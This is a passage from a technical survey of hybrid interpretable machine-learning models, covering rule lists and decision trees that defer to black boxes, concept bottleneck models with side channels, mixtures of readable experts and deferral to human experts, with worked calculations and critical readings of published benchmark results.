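Ferry and colleagues' bound on a hybrid's error, the source of the "sweet spot" in coverage, applies to both orders of training. Let c be the coverage and M the number of training records. Let S be the number of different simple models that training could choose from, and B the number of different black boxes. If the developer already knows which inputs the simple model should take, the probability that the trained hybrid's error exceeds ε is at most

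B × (c + (1 − c)e^(−ε))^M + S × (1 − c + c × e^(−ε))^M − (B − 1) × c^M − (S − 1) × (1 − c)^M

The first term concerns bad black boxes that look perfect in training. Each training record goes to the simple model with probability c and tests the black box with probability 1 − c. Each test multiplies a bad black box's chance of going unnoticed by e^(−ε). This term grows with coverage because there are fewer tests. The S term is the same calculation for the simple model, and it shrinks as coverage rises. The two subtractions account for the chance that one side receives no records, which is negligible in a large dataset.

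Ferry and colleagues use small trees with three levels of questions about 200 yes-or-no features, which gives about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ simple models. Suppose there are ten times as many black boxes as simple models, and 1,000 training records. At 50% coverage, the probability of an error above 10% is at most about 2.3%. At 20% or 80% coverage, the formula gives an upper bound in the billions, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

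The sweet spot is the coverage at which the guarantee is tightest, which isn't necessarily where accuracy is highest. Ferry and colleagues compare divisions of the data that all allow a hybrid with perfect accuracy on the training data, so that accuracy couldn't distinguish between them.

The bound relies on the strong assumptions that both classes of model are finite and that some hybrid makes no errors. The second assumption fails on any dataset where identical records have different labels, and HybridCORELS has a term in its objective for such records. If the developer doesn't know the right division in advance, the bound becomes a sum over every possible division, which makes it even looser.

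Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, prove a guarantee about the training algorithm instead. Their hybrid checks each input against an ordered list of rules and sends it to the black box if no rule matches. If the best possible list has k rules, coverage c and b mistakes, their algorithm finds one with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and at most 4b mistakes. For example, if the best list has five rules and covers 60% of the data with ten mistakes, the algorithm could return a list with as many as 20 rules, as little as 30% coverage and as many as 40 mistakes. This guarantee is much weaker than the certificate from a completed HybridCORELS search, but it holds before training starts and does not assume that a perfect hybrid exists.

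### Trees with leaves that defer

A decision tree routes each input through a series of questions to a leaf, which normally holds a class label. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) let a leaf hold "defer" instead, which sends the input to a black box. One of their trees identifies birds from predicted concepts. Two kingfishers have the same answers to its first four questions, about the bill, upperparts and breast, but only one has a grey back. The tree labels the one without a grey back a green kingfisher. The grey-backed bird goes through two more questions, about its forehead and its dagger-shaped bill, and reaches a leaf that defers. The black box then correctly identifies it as a belted kingfisher.

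Whether a leaf should defer is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 100 training points reach a leaf, 80 of them belong to the majority class, and the black box is right on 92. Predicting the majority class costs 20 errors. Deferring costs 8 errors plus the price β for each of the 100 points:

8 + 100β < 20, so β < 0.12

When the penalty β for each deferred point is 0.05, deferring gives a total loss of 13, and the leaf defers. Raising β to 0.15 increases that loss to 23, so the leaf predicts instead. In general, a leaf with n points defers when β × n is less than the number of points the black box classifies correctly minus the number in the leaf's majority class.

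A leaf defers only when the black box's accuracy on the leaf's training points exceeds the tree's by more than the penalty for deferring. If the majority class has 60 of a leaf's 100 points and the black box is right on 65, the leaf defers only when the penalty is below 0.05. With a higher penalty, it predicts the majority class, even though that is wrong for 40% of the points. A deferral therefore means that the black box did sufficiently better on similar training points, not that the tree's own prediction was especially unreliable.

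Schwartz and colleagues offer three ways to build the tree. The simplest, CART-and-convert, grows an ordinary tree with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, and then applies the leaf calculation. CART chooses questions one at a time to separate the classes, ignoring the black box.

PI-Branches searches for the best tree as a whole, penalizing each leaf and each deferral. It adapts an existing exact algorithm by changing only how a leaf is scored. The existing lower bounds still hold because deferring, like predicting, can never have a negative penalty. The features must be yes-or-no. The search needs a lot of memory and ran out on two of the 20 datasets, which had about 8,000 and 10,000 records. On five of the other 18, it returned trees without proving all of them optimal.

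PI-CART keeps CART's speed but changes how it chooses questions. CART scores a question by the entropy of the labels on each side, which is low when one class dominates. PI-CART allows each side to spread its prediction over three options: one class, the other class and "defer". Its score gives credit for deferral when

true positive rate − false positive rate > β

Both rates are the black box's rates on the points concerned. Suppose the majority class in the worked leaf is the negative one, and the black box misses four of the 20 positives and wrongly flags four of the 80 negatives. Its true positive rate is then 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.05, a difference of 0.75. PI-CART's score therefore starts to favour deferral at penalties far above 0.12, the point at which the finished leaf would actually defer. The score is only a smooth substitute for the real objective, which helps to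 explain why PI-CART didn't beat CART-and-convert on that objective even on the training data.

### Trade-offs that a price cannot reach

A price per deferral has a weakness that even an exact search cannot repair. Schwartz and colleagues show it with seven data points and trees that ask a single question. If the black box is always right, the best trees offer four choices:

| Points deferred | Errors | Total cost at price β |
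|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 + 3β |
| 4 | 1 | 1 + 4β |
| 7 | 0 | 7β |

Deferring three points gives a lower total penalty than deferring none only if β, the penalty per deferral, is below 1/3, and a lower total than deferring four only if β is above 1. No value of β satisfies both conditions, so the search never returns the tree that defers three points. A user who allows at most three deferrals must therefore accept three errors instead of two, a loss of one point in seven, or 14%. By adding more points to the example, Schwartz and colleagues bring the loss as close to 25% as they like.

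The same effect may have contributed to the jump in coverage that Ferry and colleagues saw on the census data. A small change in the penalty can make the optimum skip every tree or rule set with intermediate coverage, whatever the random seed.

A fixed limit on deferrals avoids the problem. For a tree that CART has already grown, choosing which leaves to defer under such a limit is a knapsack problem: find the set of leaves that avoids the most errors when deferred, while keeping their combined share of the data within the limit. Knapsack problems are hard in general, but a readable tree has few enough leaves for standard software to find the exact solution. On 13 real datasets, the exact solution improved accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average over the penalty-based rule, so the penalty is usually good enough.

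### How much could a smarter tree gain?

CART-and-convert ignores the black box until the tree is complete, which looks like a serious handicap. Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on it. At any allowed share of deferrals, its error exceeds that of the best possible tree by at most

R × (1 − 2R*) + δ + h

R is the error of the CART tree if it never defers, and R* is the lowest error that any tree of the same kind could reach without deferring. The term δ measures how much worse the chosen set of deferring leaves is than the best set for that tree. The term h measures how unevenly the black box's errors are spread across the data, and is zero if the black box is equally accurate everywhere.

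The argument is short when δ and h are zero. Let z be the black box's error rate plus the price β. The converted tree can defer nothing, at a cost of R, or defer everything, at a cost of z, so it costs no more than the smaller of the two. A majority vote in a leaf is wrong at most half the time, so deferring the leaf replaces an error rate of at most 1/2 with a cost of z. Deferring can therefore reduce the cost to 2z times its original value at best, so the best tree costs at least 2z × R*. The difference between these two bounds is greatest when z equals R, where it is R − 2R × R*.

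If both R and R* are 10%, a smarter method could reduce the error by at most 8 percentage points. The bound is largest, at 12.5 points, when both are 25%. A loss of that size would be large in practice, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why the three methods came within about 0.6 points of one another on average across 15 real datasets. The bound also applies only to two-class problems and to trade-offs that can be reached by setting a penalty, so it doesn't cover any gain from a fixed limit.

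When h is large, a more sophisticated way of building the tree can help. Schwartz and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the black box is always right when one yes-or-no feature is "yes" and no better than chance when it is "no". The feature carries no information about the label, so CART has no basis for splitting on it. PI-Branches and PI-CART do split on it, and they did clearly better by deferring only where the black box was right. In this dataset h is 0.125, which doubles the worst case to 25 points. A developer could check whether the black box's reliability varies between regions in this way before choosing a more complicated method than CART-and-convert.

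### Several trees in sequence

With a single tree, every deferred case still goes to the black box. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) send those cases to another small tree, which can predict or defer in turn. The black box predicts only the cases that the last tree defers. One of their models, for bike-rental data, has two trees with 13 leaves in total. Two leaves of the first tree lead to the second tree, and three leaves of the second tree lead to the black box.

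If the first tree is already optimal, growing it further cannot improve its objective. Suppose a leaf defers 100 cases with a penalty of 0.1 each, for a total of 10, and each additional question adds a penalty of 2. A subtree that matches the black box's accuracy on those cases must need at least five questions. With fewer, its penalty would be below 10, and the optimal tree would already contain it. A separate second tree can do better because it serves all the deferring leaves at once, so a question that a single tree would have to repeat under each leaf is penalized only once.

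Heile and colleagues prove that each new tree lowers the total objective by exactly the amount it saves on the cases that reach it. The proof assumes that the black box stays the same and that each tree trains only on the deferred cases. They don't train the trees that way, because of overfitting. In the worked leaf, for example, if the black box trained on the same 100 points, its 92 correct answers may partly reflect memorisation. It might do no better than the tree on new data, and deferring would then give up readable predictions without improving accuracy. A hybrid tends to defer in such leaves, because the black box appears to have its largest advantage there.

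Their training procedure therefore keeps the covered cases but gives them less weight the further they are from the deferred region:

weight = 1 for a deferred case

weight = (1 − μ) × (1 + distance)^(−γ) for a covered case

The distance is the smallest change that would make the current trees defer the case. For a number such as age, it is the difference in rank. If the trees defer people from the 70th percentile of age upwards, a person at the 50th percentile is 0.2 away. A mismatch in a category, such as type of job, adds 0.5. With μ = 0.5 and γ = 2, this person has a weight of 0.5 × 1.2⁻² = 0.35 if only their age differs. If their type of job also doesn't match, they are 0.7 away and have a weight of 0.17. When γ is zero, distance doesn't matter and the scheme is the same as HybridCORELS's, with 1 − μ in place of e^(−α).

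Each round trains a temporary black box with the current weights, then a tree that can defer to it. The next round starts from the cases that this tree defers. Training ends when no deferred cases are left, when their number stops falling, or when there are a set maximum number of trees. Any remaining cases go to a final black box. The first tree therefore learns when to defer to a black box, but in use it defers to the second tree. Heile and colleagues offer an optional step that retrains each tree against the models that actually follow it. They usually found this step unnecessary, although it clearly helped on some datasets, such as one of tic-tac-toe positions.

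The sequence remains fairly readable. Heile and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a rule list with one rule for each leaf that makes a prediction, and no rule has more conditions than its tree has levels. A majority vote among ordinary trees can be much harder to write as rules. For ten trees with four levels each, some rules may need 20 conditions.

However, a short rule from the second tree gives only part of the reason for its prediction, because it applies only to cases that the first tree deferred. The full reason includes the path through the first tree, and with two four-level trees it can contain eight conditions. When both trees defer a case, those conditions explain why it went to the black box, but not how the black box made its prediction.

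## What other ways are there to combine concepts with an opaque network?

In a routed hybrid, either a readable model or an opaque one predicts the label for each input. Some other designs add the outputs of both models on every input. Others replace the opaque model with additional readable models or with a person. Most of these designs still have an opaque network somewhere besides the concept predictor, and its position determines how much a reader can learn from an explanation.

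### Adding an opaque score to every prediction

The hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck model, or PCBM-h, adds an opaque correction to a readable score. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe it as one of a family of such models. If the readable part is a weighted sum, the score for class k is

scoreₖ(x) = wₖ · c(x) + bₖ + rₖ(x)

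Here c(x) is the list of concept values, wₖ holds the weights for class k, and bₖ is a constant. An opaque network computes the last term, the additive residual rₖ(x).

Suppose the concepts give a photograph a score of 2.0 for warbler and 1.2 for sparrow, and the residual adds 0.1 to warbler and 1.4 to sparrow. The totals are 2.1 and 2.6, so the model predicts sparrow, even though the concept scores alone favour warbler. On another photograph, the residual might add 0.3 to both scores and leave the prediction unchanged. The concept weights are readable in both cases, but they account for the prediction only in the second. Ghosh and colleagues compared their routed experts with PCBM-h partly for this reason.

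An additive residual is one kind of side channel, the direct path from image to label that Koh and colleagues suggested for incomplete concepts. Debot and Marra put the whole family into one formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(z | x) × p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all possible values of the concepts c and the side channel z. The side channel can be a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, a choice of which rule to apply, or, in PCBM-h, the single correction.

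Debot and Marra distinguish two things people may mean when they call such a model interpretable. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can read the last step, from concepts and side channel to label. It is representation-interpretable if that step uses only quantities that mean something to a person. For example, if a linear layer takes the concepts and one side-channel neuron that already encodes the label, the layer can put all its weight on that neuron. A person can then read the layer perfectly but learn only that the answer came from the neuron.

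### How much does the answer depend on the side channel?

The Sidechannel Independence Score, which Debot and Marra introduced, measures this dependence by switching the side channel off. The model first predicts normally. It then predicts again with z fixed at a value that is the same for every image, such as the average over the training data. The score is the share of inputs on which the two labels agree:

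SIS = average over inputs of [label with the side channel = label without it]

The bracket is 1 when the labels match and 0 when they differ. A score of 100% means removing the side channel never changes the answer. The score is an estimate from test data, and Debot and Marra understate its uncertainty. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but their own formula yields about 56% to 64%. An interval as narrow as theirs would require about 4,600 images.

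They tested five designs on two tasks. One was to predict whether a celebrity's face counts as male, young or attractive, using other facial attributes as concepts. These concepts don't contain enough information for the task. The other was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts, which fully determine the answer. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both tasks. Even designs that could have computed the sum from the digits alone relied on the side channel, because nothing in their training discouraged it.

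The remedy is to penalize the difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. The effect is clearest in a model with a single linear layer over the concepts and the side-channel neurons. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" were on anonymous neurons. Adding it shifted the large weights to concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Debot and Marra didn't test PCBM-h, but this linear model has the same additive form, with one sum over concepts and another over the side channel.

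The penalty cannot help when the readable part is too simple for the task. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express that, so a linear model has to get the combination from its side channel, even though the concepts contain all the information. On the digit task, the linear models were accurate only when they relied on the side channel.

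The score has two weaknesses. For models trained without the penalty, the replacement value is an average that the last layer may never have received in training, so some answers may change only because the input is unfamiliar. Models trained with the penalty learn their replacement value, which favours them in the comparison. The score can also be high for a model that ignores its concepts. If such a model answers "young" for 80% of faces, and "young" is also its fixed answer with the side channel off, it scores 80%.

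Routing makes it easier to establish how much the answers depend on the residual. In "route, interpret, repeat", both the selectors and the experts take only concept values as input, so removing the residual doesn't change the answer for any input that an expert handles. Leakage aside, the share of answers that stay the same without the residual is at least the coverage, which is the share of inputs that experts handle.

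### Several readable formulas and no residual

Another approach removes the residual and sends every input to one of several readable experts. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) learns a fixed set of logic rules over the concepts. A neural selector picks one rule based on the image, and that rule determines the label.

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, extend the idea from logic rules to any type of formula:

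p(y | x) = Σ p(m | x) × p(y | c, tₘ)

The sum runs over the experts, tₘ is the formula of expert m, and p(m | x) is the probability that the selector picks it. During training, the selector's choices gradually become more definite. In use, the model samples one expert and applies only that expert's formula.

In the linear version, each expert is a weighted sum of concepts, with separate weights for each class. In the symbolic version, the user lists the operations that a formula may contain, such as addition and multiplication. Its training has three stages. First, small neural networks stand in for the experts so that the selector can learn to divide the data. A search program then looks for a short formula that reproduces each network's predictions on its share of the data. Finally, the formulas replace the networks, and further training adjusts their numerical constants.

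The type of formula can matter more than the number of experts. One task was to predict the horizontal position of a swinging pendulum from an image, with two angles as concepts. The symbolic version found the true relationship, 8.00 × sin(θ) + 10.00. With one expert, its error averaged 0.33 over several runs, compared with 3.04 for one linear expert and 0.72 for five linear experts.

De Santis and colleagues also prove a bound on the error when linear experts approximate a smooth curve. The bound shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/n), where M is the number of experts and n the number of concepts. Halving the bound takes twice as many experts with two concepts, but 2⁵⁶ times as many with the 112 bird concepts. There can therefore be no general guarantee that a few linear experts will follow a complicated relationship among many concepts.

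On image classification, nearly all of the linear version's improvement came from the second expert. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Task | 1 expert | 2 experts | 3 experts | 5 experts | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 concepts | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 74.2 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
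| Birds, short concept list | 54.6 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

The symbolic version improved more steadily on the short bird list, from 55.6% with one expert to 60.4% with two and 70.9% with five.

CMR did well with few concepts but failed with many, getting less than 1% of the birds right with the full list. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to rules that require every condition to hold. If each concept value is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all the inputs to a rule are right 77% of the time with five conditions and 0.6% of the time with 100. A few wrong values affect a weighted sum much less.

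### What the second expert adds

The selector, which takes the image as input, must have supplied the extra information that raised accuracy on the animals from 74.2% to 97.3%, so the gain came with some loss of readability. De Santis and colleagues present the gain as evidence that several experts can make up for missing concepts, but a formula over nine concepts cannot recover information that those concepts lack. When they replaced the single linear expert with a neural network that took the same nine concepts, accuracy was still only 74.5%, so the limit was the information in the concepts. With two such networks, accuracy was 96.7%.

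Suppose deer and antelope have the same values for all nine concepts. A single formula has to give them the same label. With two formulas, the first can output "deer" for those values and the second "antelope", so the label depends on which formula the opaque selector chooses. The reader sees a valid formula with sensible weights, even though it was the selector that distinguished the two species.

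This makes the choice of expert a side channel, which is how Debot and Marra classify rule selection in CMR. CMR also had a low independence score when they trained it only for accuracy. On the digit task, they fixed this by adding rules learned by a decision tree, which gave CMR nearly perfect accuracy and independence.

A selector with few options is at least a narrow side channel, since a choice between two experts carries at most one bit of information per image, and a choice among five at most about 2.3 bits. De Santis and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by making the inputs half random noise and then correcting the concept values by hand. The symbolic version recovered much of its accuracy, while a rival model that generates a new formula for every input struggled to recover even with every concept corrected.

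Sometimes a person can also check the selector's choice. In one task the image shows two digits with an arithmetic sign between them, and only the digits are concepts, so the selector has to recognise the sign and pick the matching formula. If it picks multiplication for a plus sign, anyone can see the mistake. A person can make the same check for the deer and the antelope only if they already know which animal is in the photograph.

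De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box. Part of each decision therefore remains unexplained, even though their experts cover every input and coverage would be measured as 100%.

### Readable experts alongside a neural one

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for tables and time series that takes ordinary columns as input and has no concept predictor. One version uses only interpretable experts. A second, hierarchical version first decides whether to send an input to a neural network, and if not, picks one of the interpretable experts. The neural network is trained beforehand, while the interpretable experts and the assignment module are trained together.

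The main part of the training loss for one input is, apart from a constant,

−log Σ wᵢ × exp(−(y − fᵢ(x))² / 2)

where wᵢ is the weight that the assignment module gives expert i, fᵢ(x) is that expert's prediction and y is the true value. This loss rewards specialisation. If two experts have equal weights, one is exactly right and the other is off by 3, the loss is 0.68. If both are off by 1.5, it is 1.13. Further terms keep all the experts in use and make their predictions differ. The hierarchical version also adds α times the average weight on the neural network, so α works as a price for deferral, like β in the rule-based hybrids.

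The clearest results come from data on daily shop sales. The neural network's typical error was 458, compared with 1,499 for a single linear model and 1,181 for a single soft decision tree, which sends each input partly down both branches. Using twenty soft trees with a neural assignment module reduced the error to 548. When Ismail and colleagues added the neural network as an option, the trees made 43% of the predictions and the overall error was 452. The apparent improvement of 6 over the neural network alone is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 14, so it is safer to conclude only that 43% of the cases could be explained without reducing accuracy.

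Making the assignment readable as well worsened the results. With a linear assignment module, the hierarchical version gave 40% of cases to the trees at an error of 487. When the twenty trees had no neural network to fall back on, the same change raised their error from 548 to 821. Accuracy on this task therefore depended largely on how the expert was chosen.

Ismail and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 15 participants whether a change to an input would raise, lower or not affect the predicted sales. Participants were right 69% of the time with explanations from the readable experts and 42% with SHAP, a common method for explaining a black box after training. However, the two explanations described different models, and the readable model, which used a linear assignment module, had a much larger error on the sales data than the neural network that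 SHAP explained.

InterpretCC, from Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*, makes every expert a neural network and explains only what each one receives. A user first sorts the features into named groups. For a student on an online course, the groups might be effort, regularity and control. Each group has its own network fᵢ, and a gating network sets its weight Gᵢ:

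output = Σ Gᵢ(x) × fᵢ(features in group i)

For any one student, most of the weights are zero. The explanation lists the groups with nonzero weights and how much each counted, but it doesn't show how a network combined the features within its group. A simpler version selects individual features and passes them to one network. On the course data, it used about 10% of the 45 features per student.

InterpretCC was mostly about as accurate as ordinary networks. On a breast cancer dataset, the version that groups features was 94.9% accurate, compared with 89.7% for the ordinary network and 78.2% for the version that selects single features. For the four online courses, Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of grouping the features and reported the best one for each course in their main results. A single grouping from GPT-4 averaged 78.1% across all four courses, compared with 76.7% for the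 ordinary network, a difference well within the variation between runs.

They also asked 56 teachers to rate explanations of predictions for four students. The version that selects single features scored 3.78 out of 5 overall, and the version with groups scored 3.41. Two earlier interpretable models scored 3.38 and 3.20.

Swamy and colleagues want to be able to say, for example, that the model used only a student's regularity and video watching. That claim is too strong, because the gating network receives all the features. A student's forum activity could lead the gate to select regularity and video watching without appearing in the explanation. They defend the opaque gate by arguing that teachers can act on knowing which features the model used, but not on knowing why it selected them.

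*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) uses interpretable models for both the experts and the gate. The experts are shallow decision trees, linear classifiers and quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical method that draws curved boundaries between classes. The gate is linear, so a person can read its weights. The model predicts with a weighted average of the experts' class probabilities.

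Training alternates between dividing the examples among the experts and refitting the experts. An expert's share of an example is its gate weight times the probability it gave the true label, divided by the total of these products for all experts. Suppose the gate weights are 0.5 for the tree, 0.3 for the linear classifier and 0.2 for the quadratic one, and their probabilities for the true label are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The shares are then about 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The linear classifier's share is larger than its gate weight because it gave the true label the highest probability. The next round moves the gate weights towards these shares.

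Giving up the black box can reduce accuracy. A random forest, a large ensemble of trees, was better than the mixture at telling mines from rocks by sonar (80% against 73%) and at classifying wines (99% against 94%). On most of the other real datasets, the two were within about two points. The mixture's largest advantage was on census incomes (85.0% against 78.9%), but its figure there is the better of two scores. When one expert handles more than 90% of the cases, Chatterjee and colleagues also train it separately and report the higher score, and the linear classifier handled 90.2% of the census cases.

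### A person in place of the black box

A hybrid can also defer to a person, whose time is expensive and who makes mistakes too. A common way to train such a system treats "defer" as an additional class. The loss for one example is

−log p(y) − [the person is right] × log p(defer)

where y is the true label and the bracket is 1 if the person labelled the example correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, for inputs of a certain kind, the most likely label is correct 70% of the time and the person is correct 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 0.7/1.8, or 0.39, and "defer" a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. The model therefore defers. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the probabilities would be 0.44 and 0.38, and the model would answer itself. This is Chow's rule with the person's accuracy as the threshold. The threshold can differ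 from one kind of case to another, because people are better at some cases than others.

A concept model can defer single concepts to a person instead of the whole decision. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) uses learning to defer for concept corrections, and allows for people who sometimes correct wrongly. If the model is uncertain about the colour of a bird's legs, a person can supply the colour, and the readable label predictor still decides the species. The decision is therefore still explained, unlike when the whole case goes to a neural residual. But if the person gets the colour wrong, the label predictor uses the wrong colour. In *DeCoDe* (2025), the model, the person or both together can make the decision.

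Koh and colleagues noted that a side channel can weaken the effect of such corrections. Debot and Marra found that their penalty on side-channel use made models respond better to corrections.

### Text and language models

Researchers have applied two of these designs to text, both with fairly small language models. Swamy and colleagues used InterpretCC with the language model DistilBERT to sort news articles into four topics and to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They assigned each word to one of ten subject areas from the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books, and gave each area its own expert. Accuracy was 90.4% on the news and 91.8% on the reviews, about the same as for DistilBERT without the subject areas.

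The explanations were less convincing. The news model used the subject area "language" far more often than most others. This area also had a high weight on the reviews, where Swamy and colleagues suspect it was a catch-all for words with little relation to any Dewey subject. If so, a reader learns almost nothing about a review from an explanation that names "language". Explanations made of single words were no clearer on the reviews, since the model kept about 60% of the words in sentences that averaged only seven.

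De Santis and colleagues used Flan-T5, a language model, to encode short arithmetic problems written in English. The concepts are the numbers in the problem, and the selector picks one of four formulas. The symbolic version recovered formulas such as N₀ × (N₁ + N₂), which a person can compare with the problem's wording. Its average error was 1.33, compared with 0.79 for a black box and 2.63 for the linear version. The researchers kept only problems that fit the four most common formulas, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on more varied text.

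In both applications the output is a label or a number. Neither explains text that a language model writes, where a single answer involves many word choices and an expert has no short list of classes to pick from.

### A full explanation for some cases or a partial one for all

Routed hybrids and additive models distribute explanations differently across inputs. Suppose a routed hybrid covers 70% of 1,000 photographs and an additive model has an independence score of 70%. The routed hybrid provides a rule that produced the label for 700 photographs and no explanation for the other 300. The additive model provides a list of concept weights for all 1,000, but for 300 of them, the concepts without the residual would have led to a different label.

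A user of the additive model can find those 300 photographs by running the model on each photograph with and without the residual and flagging those whose label changes. The model could then present its concept weights as an explanation only when the two labels agree, which amounts to routing after the predictions are made. Even then, agreement shows only that the concepts would have been enough to produce that label. The residual may still have made the model more confident or cancelled out another part of the score.

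The better choice depends on what the user needs. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis needs to know that the stated reasons produced it, and partial reasons could mislead. A researcher who wants to know which concepts are generally evidence for a disease may prefer some information about every patient, including the unusual ones that a routed hybrid would leave to its black box.

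## How much of the data ends up explained, and what does it cost in accuracy?

In published experiments, interpretable experts cover about 40% to 98% of the inputs. The highest figures come from "route, interpret, repeat" on images. Its experts covered at least 90% of every test set, and the complete system was 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the black box on birds and animals. On tables of records, rules or small trees often cover 70% or more of the cases while reducing accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies differ in what they count as explained and in which model they compare the hybrid with.

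### Seven image benchmarks from 2023

Ghosh and colleagues tested "route, interpret, repeat" on birds, animals, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The table gives averages over five training runs, using accuracy for the bird and animal data and AUROC for the medical data.

| Task and black box | Coverage | Experts, covered images only | Experts and residual, all images | Black box, all images | PCBM-h, all images | One expert, all images |
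|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, convolutional | 90% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Birds, transformer | 95% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Animals, convolutional | 91% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Animals, transformer | 94% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Skin lesions | 90% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions, new collection | 94% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
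| X-rays, fluid around the lungs | 98% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

PCBM-h is the additive model from the previous section. In the last column, a single small network of the same type as the experts classifies every image.

The complete hybrid system is a few percentage points less accurate than the black box, but the relative increase in errors is larger. With the convolutional network, the hybrid misidentifies 16 of every hundred birds, compared with 12 for the black box. With the transformer, it misidentifies six of every hundred animals, compared with one.

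Part of the accuracy loss builds up over the rounds. With the transformer on the bird photographs, the expert and residual together were about 92% accurate after the first round, the same as the black box, but the residual still classified most of the photographs. By the last round, the experts classified 95% of the photographs and the system's accuracy had fallen to 90%.

### Comparing the models on the same images

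Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the black box's performance. For birds with the convolutional network, they compare the experts' 0.86 with the black box's 0.88. But the experts' figure covers only the 90% of photographs that the selectors sent to them, while the black box's figure also includes the hard 10% that remained.

A rough correction from the published figures puts the residual's accuracy at about 0.66. Out of 1,000 photographs, the experts classify 900 and get 86% of them right, which is 774. The complete system gets 840 right, so the residual must classify the other 66 correctly out of its 100 photographs.

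Now suppose that the original network does equally badly on those 100 photographs. It gets 880 right in total, so 814 of its correct answers are among the 900 photographs that the experts cover, an accuracy of 0.90. The experts are then more than four points behind the black box on those 900 photographs, rather than two.

This is an inference from rounded numbers, and the residual's accuracy is especially sensitive to the rounding. If each published figure could be off by half a point, the residual's accuracy could be anything from 0.55 to 0.76. The gap between the experts and the black box is more stable. When the residual and the original network are equally accurate on the deferred images, all of the lost accuracy must come from the covered ones, so

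gap on covered images = (black box accuracy − hybrid accuracy) / coverage

For these birds it is 0.04 / 0.9 = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points, but because the figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from 3.3 to 5.6. The black box's accuracy on the covered photographs would be between 0.89 and 0.92.

The same formula gives a gap of about two points instead of one for birds with the transformer, and about three instead of two for animals with the convolutional network. For animals with the transformer, the formula implies that the black box has an accuracy of 1.02 on the covered images, which is impossible.

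The assumption behind the formula must therefore be wrong for that system. Out of 1,000 photographs, the experts handle 940 and get about 912 of them right. The complete system gets 940 of the 1,000 right, so the residual is right on only about 28 of the remaining 60, or 47%. The original network makes ten errors on the whole set, so it must be right on at least 50 of the same 60. Even with the most favourable rounding, the residual is at most 66% accurate on those photographs and the original network at least 73%.

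In this case, some of the lost accuracy comes from replacing the black box with a worse network for the images the experts don't handle, not from using interpretable experts. Sending those images to the original black box would give the system an accuracy of about 0.96 instead of 0.94, at the same coverage.

This kind of calculation doesn't work for the medical results, which are reported as AUROC. Accuracy over a whole test set is the weighted average of the accuracies on its parts, but AUROC is not, because it also depends on pairs of images in which one went to an expert and the other to the residual. Only the figures for all images are comparable, and on those the complete system is three to five points below the black box.

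### When are several experts worth it?

A developer who wants readable decisions could also train one expert and use it for every input. Coverage would be 100%, with no selectors and no residual. Ghosh and colleagues report that their experts beat such models on most benchmarks, but here too they score the experts only on covered images and the single models on all images. It would be fairer to compare the complete hybrid with the single expert.

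The hybrid's advantage over the single expert depends on how far the single expert is behind the black box. On the birds with the convolutional network, the new skin-lesion collection and the X-rays, the single expert was 8 to 12 points behind, and the hybrid improved on its score by 4 to 9 points. On the other four benchmarks, the single expert was at most four points behind, and the hybrid was one point better than it on two and two points worse on the other two. One of those two losses, on the first skin-lesion collection, could be chance, since the single expert's score there has a standard error of about two points.

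The hybrid can be unnecessary when the concepts are good. The animal dataset has 85 carefully annotated attributes, and an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on them reached an accuracy of 0.88 with the convolutional network. This was one point below the black box and two points above the hybrid, which also leaves 9% of the images unexplained. On the bird dataset with the transformer, the hybrid is one point more accurate than a single expert, but it needs six experts, six selectors and a residual.

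PCBM-h was more accurate than the complete hybrid on six of the seven benchmarks, by one to four points. Its opaque part contributes to every prediction, so none of its cases count as covered. Ghosh and colleagues attribute its advantage to training the opaque part on all the data, which lets it correct the readable part's mistakes.

### Why 57% and 90% are not on one scale

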